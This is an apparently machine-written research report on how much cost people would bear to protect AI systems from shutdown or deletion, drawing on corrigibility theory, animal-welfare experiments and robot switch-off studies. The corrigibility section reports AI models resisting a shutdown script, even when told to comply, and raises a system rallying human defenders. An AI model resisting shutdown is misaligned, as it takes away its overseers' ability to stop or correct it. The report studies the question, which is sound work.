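# How much cost the public will bear to protect AI systems, and what this means for shutdown

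## What could be done to an AI system, and how willingness to bear a cost is measured

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to bring about or prevent something. Economists have long estimated it for goods such as clean water and wildlife. Researchers can also ask how much money, convenience or safety people would give up to stop a company from deleting an AI model, changing it or switching it off.

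How much cost the public will bear to protect AI systems matters for safety because the people responsible for a faulty system expect to be able to correct or stop it. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, warned that people who see AI systems as sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, may oppose safety measures. They might regard training a system to share human values as "brainwashing". *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) raises a similar worry that, in an emergency, people who believe a machine is conscious could hesitate to modify or stop it. Both worries apply even if people are wrong about the system being sentient or conscious.

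### What there is to switch off

A trained AI model is a set of files that hold its weights, "the numerical parameters often described as the model's brains" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The files do nothing until a company loads them onto chips in a data centre, and a popular model runs as many copies at once. The company builds a service around those copies, such as a chat app with its own name, instructions and memory of past conversations. The NTIA, a US government agency, likewise distinguishes a base model from the consumer-facing system that a developer makes from it.

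Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a company may route successive messages in one chatbot conversation to servers in different states, while a single chip handles several users' conversations at once. They therefore distinguish the model (its architecture and weights) from the physical instance (a chip running it) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on).

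A company can also withdraw a model from one service while continuing to run it elsewhere. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model with many devoted users, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it stayed available through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Old conversations moved to newer models by default. OpenAI plans to remove the last two listed versions from the API on 14 January 2027, according to its schedule for developers.

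### Five ways to act on a system

"Switching off an AI" can mean several different acts, and they differ a good deal in what a person would be objecting to.

| Action | What it involves | What is lost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The system stops running | The service, and any unsaved work in progress | Yes, if someone keeps the weights |
| Deletion | Someone destroys the stored weights, so that the model cannot run again | The model itself | No |
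| Retirement | A company withdraws a model from use, with or without deletion | Users' access | Yes, unless the company also deletes the weights |
| Retraining | Further training changes the model's behaviour | The earlier version, as the one that runs | Yes, if a copy of the earlier weights survives |
| Restriction | The operator limits what a running model may do, say, remember or have access to | Some abilities, sometimes memories | Usually, though erased memories need a backup |

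Companies use these words in their own ways. OpenAI uses "shutdown" for the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, but some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that date, so a model can be "shut down" and still be running. The equivalent word in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is "retired", and requests to a retired model fail. But Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after retiring it on 5 January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

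Developers seem to rarely delete AI models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* concludes that retiring a model "almost never" means deleting it, except that customised versions tend to disappear along with their base model. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may hold a copy, and no single company can switch the model off.

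A backup does not settle the matter for everyone, because people can disagree about what they want to save. Beckmann and Butlin set out several candidates for the "mind", if there is one. On the virtual instance view, a mind belongs to one model in one conversation, so a chat that passed from GPT-4o to a newer model would have involved two minds. The philosopher David Chalmers favours the thread, the chain of successive instances that carry on a conversation, and on his view the same individual would have continued through the change of model. A third candidate is the persona, the character a model presents. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic have proposed the Assistant persona, rather than the underlying model, as the object of moral consideration. Someone who agrees could readily accept a change of hardware but object strongly to retraining that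 alters the character. Few users will have worked out a position, but their leanings affect which of the five acts they would resist.

### Corrigibility, and what it leaves out

Most technical research on shutdown has dealt with resistance from the machine. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a goal-directed system would by default have reasons to resist. The definition has four conditions. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, including when it creates new systems.

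A toy example shows why this is hard to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects to score 10 by continuing its task, and that its designers award it 6 for shutting down when someone presses a button. The agent then gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button, through deceit if necessary. If the designers raise the award to 14, it gains by getting someone to press it. The award must be exactly 10 for the agent to have no reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues explored ways to maintain this indifference and knew of none that met all their requirements.

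Researchers still disagree about how serious this difficulty is in practice. Thorstad (2026) argued in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that existing theory and tests do not yet show that capable agents would resist shutdown when catastrophe was at stake. He examined an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. No one in these tests was at risk of real harm, so they are weak evidence either for or against resistance in emergencies.

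Even if engineers solved this problem completely, outside pressure could still prevent a shutdown. All four of the 2015 conditions concern the system's conduct, chiefly towards its programmers, and don't cover what users, employees, judges or voters do to the programmers. A perfectly corrigible system stops when someone presses the button, but if a court order or the fear of losing customers keeps the operator from pressing it, the system can keep running without breaking any condition. A system that stirred up its own defenders would arguably break the fourth condition, since it would be eroding its programmers' ability to stop it, but people can also defend a system that hasn't asked them to.

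In a *Science* article quoted in the essay *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino wrote that if AI systems had a right to survival, there might be little lawful room to shut them down. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) suggests avoiding this problem by building AI that is provably not conscious, which would make it easier to justify retiring old models and resetting memories. This would do more to reduce opposition from people who fear the AI would be harmed than from people who love it or rely on it.

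### Three reasons to protect a system, and a rule for when people act

Moral concern means caring about what happens to a being for its own sake. Attachment is a personal bond with a particular system, and a person can feel it without believing that the system can suffer, much as people grieve for a lost ring. The last reason is use, meaning that the system does something for its user that a replacement would do worse. In its list of the downsides of retiring models, Anthropic mentions use and attachment together ("especially useful or compelling") and lists the models' own welfare separately, calling it the most speculative.

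In real disputes the reasons mix. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it for paying customers within days (Fortune, 2026). A protester could have been motivated by the system's usefulness, moral concern for it, or attachment to it. Some had other reasons. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, asked whether the company would keep the weights, arguing that deleting them would destroy a historical record. The main reasons are still worth separating because they respond to different things. A better replacement weakens the case based on usefulness, and good evidence that the system cannot suffer weakens moral concern, but neither does much to reduce attachment.

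A simple rule puts the three together. A person acts to protect a system when

**p × h + a + u > c**

Here *p* is the probability the person assigns to the system being capable of being harmed, and *h* is the money value they place on preventing that harm if it is real. *a* is the value of attachment, *u* is the value of the person's own use, and *c* is the cost of acting.

In an example with invented figures, a woman can save her favourite chatbot from deletion by paying $15. She thinks there is a 10% chance that deletion would harm it and would pay $50 to prevent a harm she was sure of, so her moral concern is worth 0.1 × $50 = $5. Her attachment to the chatbot is worth another $8 to her, and her use of it $4. The total is $17, so she would pay $15 but not $20. If an expert persuades her that the chatbot cannot be harmed, the total falls to $12, so she would no longer pay $15 but would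 still pay $10. Her neighbour shares her original beliefs but has never used the chatbot, so he would pay at most $5. He would pay $15 only if he thought the chance of harm was above 30%.

Her total also depends on what is done to the AI system. If the company promises to keep the weights, the woman might put the harm at $10 instead of $50. Her total then drops to $13, and she lets the shutdown go ahead.

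The rule is crude in ways that affect how to read the evidence. It assumes that the action works. Someone who cares only about the result should scale down the left-hand side when a petition has a small chance of success, though many people sign petitions just to be heard. The rule also treats moral concern as a quantity, while some people will hold that one must never destroy a being that might suffer, whatever the odds. The danger that a running system poses to strangers counts toward *c* only to the extent that the person cares about strangers. The rule does usefully separate belief from motivation. Caviola notes that people might say an AI is sentient and still not treat the issue as important when they vote, in which case *p* would be high and *h* low.

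### How researchers find the price

The most direct method is to offer something at a real price and see who accepts. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, call this a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They point out that it doesn't show the most a buyer would pay, since someone who buys at $2 might have paid $2.01 or $20.

Economists can get a more exact figure with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The participant names a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Participants do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because the bid determines only whether they buy, not the price they pay. Someone who values an item at $6 but bids $4 misses the chance to buy it when the price is $5. If she bids $8 and the price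 is $7, she pays a dollar more than the item is worth to her.

Berry and colleagues used the method to sell water filters in a study of 1,265 people in 15 villages in northern Ghana, and randomly assigned some participants to ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offers instead. People accepted those offers consistently more often than the bids predicted, and the researchers could not establish why. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing evidence that bids shift with the range from which the price is drawn. So even methods that use real money can produce different estimates of what a thing is worth to the same population.

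Willingness to bear a cost also depends on whether people are buying something or giving it up. Berry and colleagues cite a study in Uganda in which people were less willing to sell a bednet they had received for free than to buy one at the same price. Users about to lose a model are like the bednet owners, so measuring what new users would pay for it could understate how hard existing users will fight to keep it. However, the gap between buyers and sellers vanished in *Private Valuation of a Public Good in Three Auction Mechanisms* when participants repeated the random-price procedure, so it is not a fixed feature of people.

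All these methods find revealed preferences, which are what people do when the cost is real. Stated preferences are what people say they would do, and researchers collect them with surveys. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes two common designs. In one, respondents say whether they would vote for a change at a specified cost to themselves. In the other, they choose between packages that differ in several features, including price. Surveys can measure "non-use" value, which doesn't show up in sales figures. For example, someone may value the survival of a whale species, or of an AI model, without ever expecting to see or use it. The *p × h* term in the rule is largely non-use value. Laboratory experiments with real payments can measure it too, but only for acts that can be carried out in a laboratory.

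The main drawback of surveys is hypothetical bias (MARBEFES, *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods*, 2026). *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) gives List and Gallet's definition, which is the difference between hypothetical and actual statements of value. The usual concern is that people say they would pay more than they actually would. Johnston and colleagues recommend questions that give respondents a reason to answer truthfully. Respondents must at least see some chance that their answers will influence the decision and that they will have to pay if it goes through. A poll that asks whether the law should protect sentient AI, with no price attached, meets neither condition.

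Real votes fall somewhere in between. The result has legal force, but one vote hardly ever decides it, so a voter can support an expensive measure at almost no expected cost to herself. A majority for protecting AI systems would therefore be weak evidence of what each voter would pay alone, though it could still bind the operator.

Another problem is insensitivity to scale, where the amount people offer hardly changes with the size of the benefit. Evidence on how common this is remains mixed. Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that well-made surveys can detect differences in scale. *Value Elicitation using BDM and a Discrete Choice Mechanism* (Roosen, Marette and Blanchemanche, 2010) found in a laboratory comparison that random-price bids responded to the quantity on offer, but simple choices did not. The problem is acute for AI because one model may take part in millions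 of conversations. A person who would pay $5 to save one chatbot would not necessarily pay $10 to save two, so multiplying her $5 by the number of running copies would produce a meaningless total.

### Four levels of cost

A finding that people "would protect" an AI system means little without the price they faced. The evidence sorts into four levels.

- **Zero.** The person ticks a box in a survey, signs an online petition or chooses the kinder of two equally easy options. Even a very small *p × h*, *a* or *u* is enough.
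- **Cents.** The person gives up small change, a few dollars at most, or a few minutes of dull work. Most experiments with real stakes can afford only this level.
- **Serious money.** The sum is large enough that the person must go without something else, such as a month's savings or a job.
- **Danger to oneself or others.** Leaving the system running, or trying to save it, puts someone's health or life at risk.

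These levels measure the cost to the person who objects, but the cost to everyone else can be far larger. Signing a petition costs the signer nothing, but a hundred thousand signatures may delay a shutdown by a week. If the system is doing damage during that week, the delay endangers people who never signed.

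## How concern for animals holds up as the price rises

Animals have no money, votes or lawyers, so their welfare depends on what people will give up for them. Researchers have studied this using real payments and actual animal deaths, which makes animals the best-measured parallel to AI systems.

### A mouse for ten euros

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested whether people would let a mouse die for money. Participants in Bonn read that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care", according to Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013). The mouse was young and healthy and could expect to live about two years. Everyone received €20 for taking part. Participants then watched a video of mice slowly dying in gas before choosing whether to take another €10 and let the mouse die, or decline the money and let it live.

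Each refusal saved a real mouse, because the mice were "surplus" animals that laboratories had bred and would otherwise have killed. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 57 of the 124 people who chose alone (46%) took €10 rather than protect a mouse. Another 96 people accepted or refused each amount on a list from €2.50 to €50, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one of these choices at random. *Homo Moralis* (Deckers, Falk and colleagues, 2021) reports that about the same share accepted €10 or less as in the simple choice. The web page *Markets Tempt* quotes a passage from the original paper reporting that 27.1% still refused at €50. Raising the price from €10 to €50 therefore roughly halved the share of people protecting the mouse, from 54% to 27%.

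These people had no bond with the mouse and no use for it, and hardly anyone doubts that a mouse can suffer. In the rule p × h + a + u > c, *a* and *u* are therefore near zero and *p* is near one, so the refusals roughly measure *h*, the value people place on preventing the harm. For just over half of the participants, *h* was above €10, and for about a quarter it was above €50. Falk and Szech speculated that those who refused every offer were following a rule that a life has no price. If so, a higher offer would not have changed their minds, but the experiment did not test this with an offer as high as €500.

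Deckers and colleagues found that men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to let the mouse die, and that vegetarians and religious participants were less likely than others to do so. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) found in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* that owning a pet made no difference, which suggests that loving one's own pet and caring about an unknown mouse are fairly separate.

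### Bargaining over the mouse

Falk and Szech also let people trade. A seller held a mouse and bargained with a buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed on a price of €8, the seller got €8, the buyer got €12, and the mouse died. They played ten rounds, one of which counted. In these pairs, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market, with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% did, and the average price of a mouse was €5.10 (The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013)). When people decided alone using the price list, offers had to rise to as much as €50 before as many accepted.

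Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. A University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), explains that traders can share the guilt or tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

The raw difference has held up, but the explanation for it has not. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, pointed out that the share of mice killed was almost the same in both settings, at 45.9% when people chose alone and 47.7% in the two-person market. More sellers were willing to trade, but a trade also needs a willing buyer, and the 72% counts each seller's lowest price in any of ten rounds. Breyer and Weimann also argued that shoppers normally choose alone at a fixed price, so the solo choice was the more typical market. According to a student essay, *Morals & Markets* (Schulz, 2018),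 Falk and Szech replied in 2015 that the killing rate was a less robust measure and that it did rise significantly in the larger market.

A stronger objection came from Bartling and colleagues, who noticed that people deciding alone had chosen once, while traders had chosen ten times. They varied the market setting and the number of choices separately with 604 people in Zurich. This time the victim was a leprosy patient, and participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for the patient's surgery. The original gap reappeared, but it came from repetition. Among people deciding alone, 41.2% accepted 10 francs or less when they chose once and 69.4% when they chose ten times. In markets, the figures were 41.8% for one round and 74.5% for ten.

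Part of that difference is arithmetic, because anyone whose price varies over ten rounds will have a lowest price below their usual one. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the shares in both ten-round settings fell to about 57%, still well above 41%. About 60% of those who chose alone ten times changed their price at least once. Most of these people required more than 10 francs in their highest-priced round, but nearly nine in ten accepted 10 or less in their lowest-priced round. A single measurement may therefore overstate how firmly people will refuse when asked repeatedly.

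The €5.10 price is also a poor measure of concern. In *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) ran markets with 640 students in which some trades cancelled a donation for measles vaccine and others harmed no one. Prices depended mostly on whether there were more buyers or sellers, and Falk and Szech's larger market had two more sellers than buyers. Moral concern showed up as fewer trades. Some people stayed out of the market, so the market price is weak evidence of what they would have accepted.

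Bartling and colleagues also asked 62 other people how most participants would judge someone who took 20 francs at the patient's expense, and 61 said most would call it inappropriate. Yet 62% of the participants who made the choice alone and only once were willing to take 20 francs or less.

### When no one person decides

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested shared responsibility more directly. They put 128 people in groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others chose. If anyone took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it, compared with 46.0% of people deciding alone about one mouse. The people deciding alone appear to be the same 124 as in the 2013 experiment, so this study extends that result rather than independently replicating it.

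The researchers explain the rise with a simple model. Suppose a participant would give up *m* euros to save the eight mice, and believes there is a probability *q* that all seven others will refuse the money. Only then does her own refusal save the mice. If she cares about results, she takes the money when

**q × m ≤ €10**

Someone who values the mice at €30 would refuse €10 if she were deciding alone. If she thinks there is only a 25% chance that everyone else will refuse, her refusal is worth €7.50 to her, so she takes the money. Participants' stated beliefs fitted this pattern: those who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were much more likely to accept. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference still refused.

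The researchers estimated from these choices that the average participant valued saving eight mice at about €71. That figure depends heavily on the model, but every mouse in every group died, which would be striking even if the value were much lower.

| Who had to agree for a mouse to die | People who accepted €10 or less | Mice that died |
|---|---|---|
| One person, alone | 46.0% | 46% |
| A buyer and a seller | 72.2% of sellers | 47.7% |
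| Any one of eight people | 58.6% | 100% |

The rule for combining people's choices mattered more here than how much they cared. If all eight had needed to agree, and each had chosen as people did alone, the mice would have died in only about one group in 500 (0.46 to the eighth power). An AI model would likewise be much harder to delete if any one of several managers could veto the decision than if any one of them could delete it alone.

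A second experiment by Falk and colleagues replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer and also found more selfish choices in groups. When participants repeated the experiment, only those in groups became more selfish. Schulz reports, however, that Bartling and Özdemir found no significant increase in selfishness in a 2017 donation game in which another player could take the money if the first refused. They concluded that the excuse that someone else will do it has little effect when people agree that the act is wrong.

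### Poisoning a fish for science

Protecting an animal can require sacrifices other than money. Bègue and Vezirian, psychologists in Grenoble, modelled an experiment on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, with a fish as the victim. Participants sat across the room from a tank containing a swimming 20-inch robotic fish that they believed was alive. They were asked to press twelve buttons in turn, each of which injected more of a drug into the water, supposedly for research on Alzheimer's disease. Labels under the buttons gave the chance that the fish would die, from 0% at the first to 50% at the sixth and 100% at the twelfth. A monitor showed the fish's heartbeat and gave audible signs of distress. If a participant hesitated, an assistant asked them to go on.

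Faunalytics' *Scientific Authority Increases Support For Animal Experimentation* reports that 23% of the 151 people in the first experiment refused to begin and 55% gave all twelve doses. In the second, with 150 people, 28% refused to begin and 44.5% gave all twelve. Before the second experiment, half the participants wrote about what they liked in science and the other half about what they disliked. Those who wrote about what they liked gave significantly more doses.

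Refusing meant only an awkward moment and, as these people saw it, some harm to medical research. About half still killed the fish, close to the 46% who let a mouse die for €10. Only 1% to 6% dropped out at each step. Most participants either objected from the start or never did, even as the fish's condition worsened. The effect of the writing task suggests that people went along more readily when they believed in the purpose, rather than simply obeying. People might likewise accept a shutdown more readily if the AI company gave a good reason for it.

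### The family dog and the foreign tourist

People seem willing to sacrifice far more for an animal when it is their own. In 2013, Topolski and colleagues asked people to imagine a bus about to hit a person and a pet, only one of whom they could save. The person ranged from a stranger to a sibling, and the pet was either the participant's own or someone else's (Faunalytics' *Choosing Between The Emotional Dog And The Rational Pal*). About 40% of participants, and about 45% of women, said they would save their own dog over a foreign tourist, according to HuffPost's *Many People Would Save Their Dog Over A Foreign Tourist, Study Says*.

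In a later study by Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), 85% of adults chose one human over one dog that belonged to nobody in particular, The Psychologist reports. The wording and samples differed, so the gap between 40% and at most 15% is only a rough guide to the effect of ownership. But the gap is large enough to suggest that attachment can lead some people to accept another person's death when general concern for animals would not.

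Nobody in either study had to act, and people might choose differently if a real bus were coming. The answers still matter for AI because they concern danger to other people, the most serious consequence of protecting something, and because many users of a popular chatbot have a relationship with it that is more like an owner's with a dog than a stranger's with a mouse.

### Voting for cage-free eggs and buying the others

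In 2008 about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 2, which banned small cages for laying hens. At the time, 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* Ten years later almost 63% approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. NC State (2022) compares that vote with shop-scanner data in which cage-free eggs made up 14% of the eggs Californians ate. Economists call this mismatch the vote-buy gap.

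Most Californians did not switch to cage-free eggs, even though the extra cost was modest. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free eggs cost $1 more per dozen, a premium of 56%. Californians eat about 300 eggs each per year, so switching would have cost a typical person around $25 a year.

Voters and shoppers are largely the same people, since 94% of American households buy eggs (WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?*). The gap between how people vote and what they buy also appears when researchers follow the same individuals. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) used real food and real money. Participants first chose among snacks, some of which contained eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban those snacks. The results gave some support to two explanations, that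 some shoppers wrongly believed they were already buying cage-free and that some voters followed what they took to be the majority.

A third possibility is that voters were getting more for their money. A hen lays very roughly 300 eggs a year, so a shopper who pays the extra $25 takes about one hen out of a cage. A ban costs her the same $25 but takes about 40 million hens out of cages, so she can sensibly want the ban and still buy the cheap eggs. But since a single vote costs her almost nothing, she can also support the ban without having thought about the $25. We can't tell from the vote totals how many supporters had considered it.

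Either way, producers have to comply with the result. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk credits his colleague Glynn Tonsor with calling Proposition 2 an "unfunded mandate", because voters imposed costs that shoppers had not shown they were willing to pay. A law against deleting AI models could pass in the same way, with votes from people who would not pay a dollar a month to store one.

In September 2022, however, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming. It would have required every farm to meet organic standards of animal welfare within 25 years and applied comparable rules to imports. Opponents warned that it would raise food prices. The vote is hard to compare with California's because the Swiss proposal covered all farm animals. Switzerland had also banned battery cages decades earlier, so voters may have felt that less remained to be fixed. Still,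 the result shows that a majority may reject a broad change when the campaign makes its cost clear, even in a wealthy country with a strong record on animal protection.

### Distance, not looking, and one animal with a name

Concern also depends on how people see the animal. In *People believe lab animals have less mental capacity than other animals*, Vezirian and Bègue-Shankland argue that people can come to see killing an animal as no real sacrifice merely because it is in a laboratory. In the rule, a person's *p* and *h* can therefore fall when an animal becomes a research tool, and perhaps also when harming it is convenient.

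People also find it easier to set aside their concern for animals when they don't see the suffering. Shoppers don't see the cages when they buy eggs, and Choices' *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?* suggests that many may misunderstand what the labels mean. This may have played a small part even in the mouse experiment. Bartling and colleagues noted that people who chose alone did so right after watching the video of the gassing, while traders played a practice round between the video and trading, which could have dulled the video's effect.

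However, people can feel more for one animal they know about than for many. After police in Idaho shot a dog called Arfee in a parked van, people held a rally and set up a "Justice for Arfee" page, and the police department apologised. A fatal police shooting of a woman in the same state less than 14 hours earlier had attracted little notice, according to *Some humans seem to care more about pets*. This is one anecdote, and the two cases differed in other ways. But in the imaginary dilemmas, concern also grew slowly with numbers. When Wilks and colleagues raised the number of dogs from one to 100, the share of adults who chose to save the human fell only from 85% to 61%.

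### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between animals and AI systems is that most people already believe animals can feel. People who took €10 for the mouse rarely doubted that it could suffer. They would be less sure about an AI system, and that doubt lowers the value of protecting it. Suppose people cared as much about a suffering AI as about a mouse, but thought there was only a one-in-five chance that it could suffer. They would then refuse €10 only if their *h* were above €50. On Falk and Szech's price list, that would cut the share who refuse from 54% to about 27%. This assumes that people discount in strict proportion to their doubt, and those who refuse on principle may not discount at all.

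Other differences could make people more protective of AI. Unlike the mouse, a chatbot may be familiar to its user after months of conversation, and it can ask to be spared. Experiments with robots and chatbots test how much these differences matter. But sparing a mouse put no one at risk, so a closer animal parallel to an emergency shutdown is a cull during a disease outbreak, when campaigns to save the animals can endanger others.

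## What makes people reluctant to damage an object or switch off a robot

People protect some things that they don't believe can feel. In 2001, people around the world were outraged when the Taliban destroyed the Buddhas of Bamiyan, statues carved into an Afghan cliff about 1,500 years earlier. New Zealand has made a river a legal person. People could come to protect an AI model in the same way, whether or not they believe it can suffer.

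### Objects that cannot feel

Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023) report five online studies in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*. In the first, 98 people rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The things came in pairs, in which one seemed valuable in its own right and the other mainly as a means to something else. Examples include an original Picasso and a print, a 300-year-old table and a new one, and an old-growth forest and a pine plantation. The average rating was 5.8 for things valuable in themselves and 3.6 for their counterparts. Suffering was relevant to one pair, a sea turtle and turtle meat, but the gap appeared in every pair.

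People object to destroying the Picasso partly because others would miss it. Concern for others was the strongest predictor of how wrong the destruction seemed, while ratings of the pain the thing would feel did not significantly improve the prediction. To remove the effect on other people, Bastian and colleagues borrowed a thought experiment from environmental ethics and asked 102 people to imagine that the last man on Earth destroys various things before he leaves for another planet. The ratings were lower, at 4.6 and 3.1, but the gap remained. A third study, with 109 people, found that neither usefulness nor economic value explained the gap.

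In the fourth study, 108 people rated 60 things on several qualities. They tended to think it more wrong to destroy things they found beautiful (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means two ratings rise together perfectly) or sacred (0.65). Age (0.49) and rarity (0.42) were related to wrongness about as strongly as having a mind (0.46), and usefulness had almost no relation to it. The ranking of these qualities depends on which things were on the list, and few of them had minds. The list included a robot as an example of something without a mind, along with a table and a digital clock.

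The same people named the least money they would accept to destroy each thing, from $100 to $1 million, or said they would never do it. These prices correlated almost perfectly with the wrongness ratings (0.96). Because the offers were hypothetical, people may have used the price scale as a second way to express disapproval.

The last study came closer to asking about effort. The researchers showed 412 people a picture of a forest, a cricket, a gemstone or a table, with a description that stressed either qualities such as beauty and rarity or the thing's usefulness and economic value. People who read about beauty and rarity thought it more wrong to destroy the thing (5.7 against 4.6) and thought the culprit deserved more punishment. Yet they did not offer significantly more time to an online campaign to shame the culprit, even though the campaign was imaginary.

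The rule p × h + a + u > c has no term for this kind of value. It could matter to someone like the poster on OpenAI's developer forum who saw deletion as the loss of a historical record. Proof that the model cannot suffer would not change that person's mind, but a promise to keep the weights might satisfy them, much as people accept that museums keep many paintings in storage. This kind of value is therefore a reason to oppose deletion, but little reason to oppose a shutdown.

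### A robot that pleads for its memory

Unlike paintings, robots behave in ways that resemble a living creature. According to the "media equation", a theory by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, people apply to machines many of the social rules they use with each other. In one of their studies, people gave more help to a computer that had worked hard for them. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, tested whether people also apply such rules when switching off a robot.

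Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the iCat, a talking, cat-like robot 38 centimetres tall. Participants read in the instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would erase its memory and personality forever, which makes the act closer to deletion than to a reversible shutdown.

When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie to switch off the robot, it began to plead, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The participant had to turn a dial to switch it off, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial moved. Turning the dial back restored the speech. No one pressed participants further, and they were free to leave the robot on, but all 38 people in the analysis switched it off.

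Participants took longest to switch off a robot that had given clever advice and asked politely before making suggestions, at 34.5 seconds on average. They took an average of 11.8 seconds for one that had given poor advice and insisted on its turn, and between 15 and 18 seconds when the robot was only clever or only polite. Each group had just 8 to 11 people, and the researchers urged great care with the results.

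Bartneck and colleagues took the hesitation as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. It could also reflect curiosity, since waiting let people hear more of the plea. Bartneck wrote in an email quoted in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots, especially when they beg for their lives* that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. The 2007 experiment could not test that, because every participant received the same warning.

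### Shocks, hammers and a toy called Frank

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, copied a version of Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the human learner. Twenty students and employees of a Dutch university taught the robot word combinations and gave it an electric shock after each mistake, increasing the voltage by 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms and produced phrases such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If someone wanted to stop, an experimenter in the room urged them to continue, up to three times.

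All twenty participants in Bartneck and Hu's experiment gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. They felt for the robot, but not enough to defy the experimenter. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, 40% of people gave the maximum shock to a human learner, and in the French experiments with a robotic fish, about half gave every dose. Bartneck and Hu concluded that the media equation, the theory that people treat media as they treat other people, has limits.

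In their other experiment, 25 design students spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. A computer then "found" that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter handed each student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it could not pass on its genes to later robots. All of the students did so, though some were unhappy about it and one commented, "The robot is innocent."

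Students hit a robot that followed a light badly about three times as often as one that followed it well. This result is hard to interpret because a single hard blow might have been meant as a mercy killing, and a capable robot might have looked more expensive. The researchers had also hoped to measure hesitation, but a faulty camera failed to record sound for two-thirds of the participants.

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) separated the effect of sympathy from that of price by varying what people read about the same toy. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, and then hit it with a mallet. Some participants first read that the toy was called Frank, that he liked to play and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about "this object", which had been around the lab for months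 and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building. The rest read no description.

People hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds before hitting the toy when they had no story about it, 6.1 seconds when it had a history but no name, and 5.4 seconds when it was called Frank and given a personality. A history therefore seems to have made people hesitate longer, while a name and a personality had no further effect. The differences only just reached statistical significance. Whether the toy moved made no overall difference, although the stories had their clearest effect when it was still.

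In Darling and colleagues' experiment, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others waited 6.4 seconds on average before hitting the toy, while low scorers waited 3.6 seconds. Compassion should not affect how expensive a toy looks, so at least some of the hesitation was probably sympathy. But a few seconds' delay is a very small sacrifice. The averages also don't show how many people would have spared the toy, because Darling and colleagues counted each refusal as a wait one second longer than the slowest blow and did not report the number of refusals.

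### Using a robot as a weight

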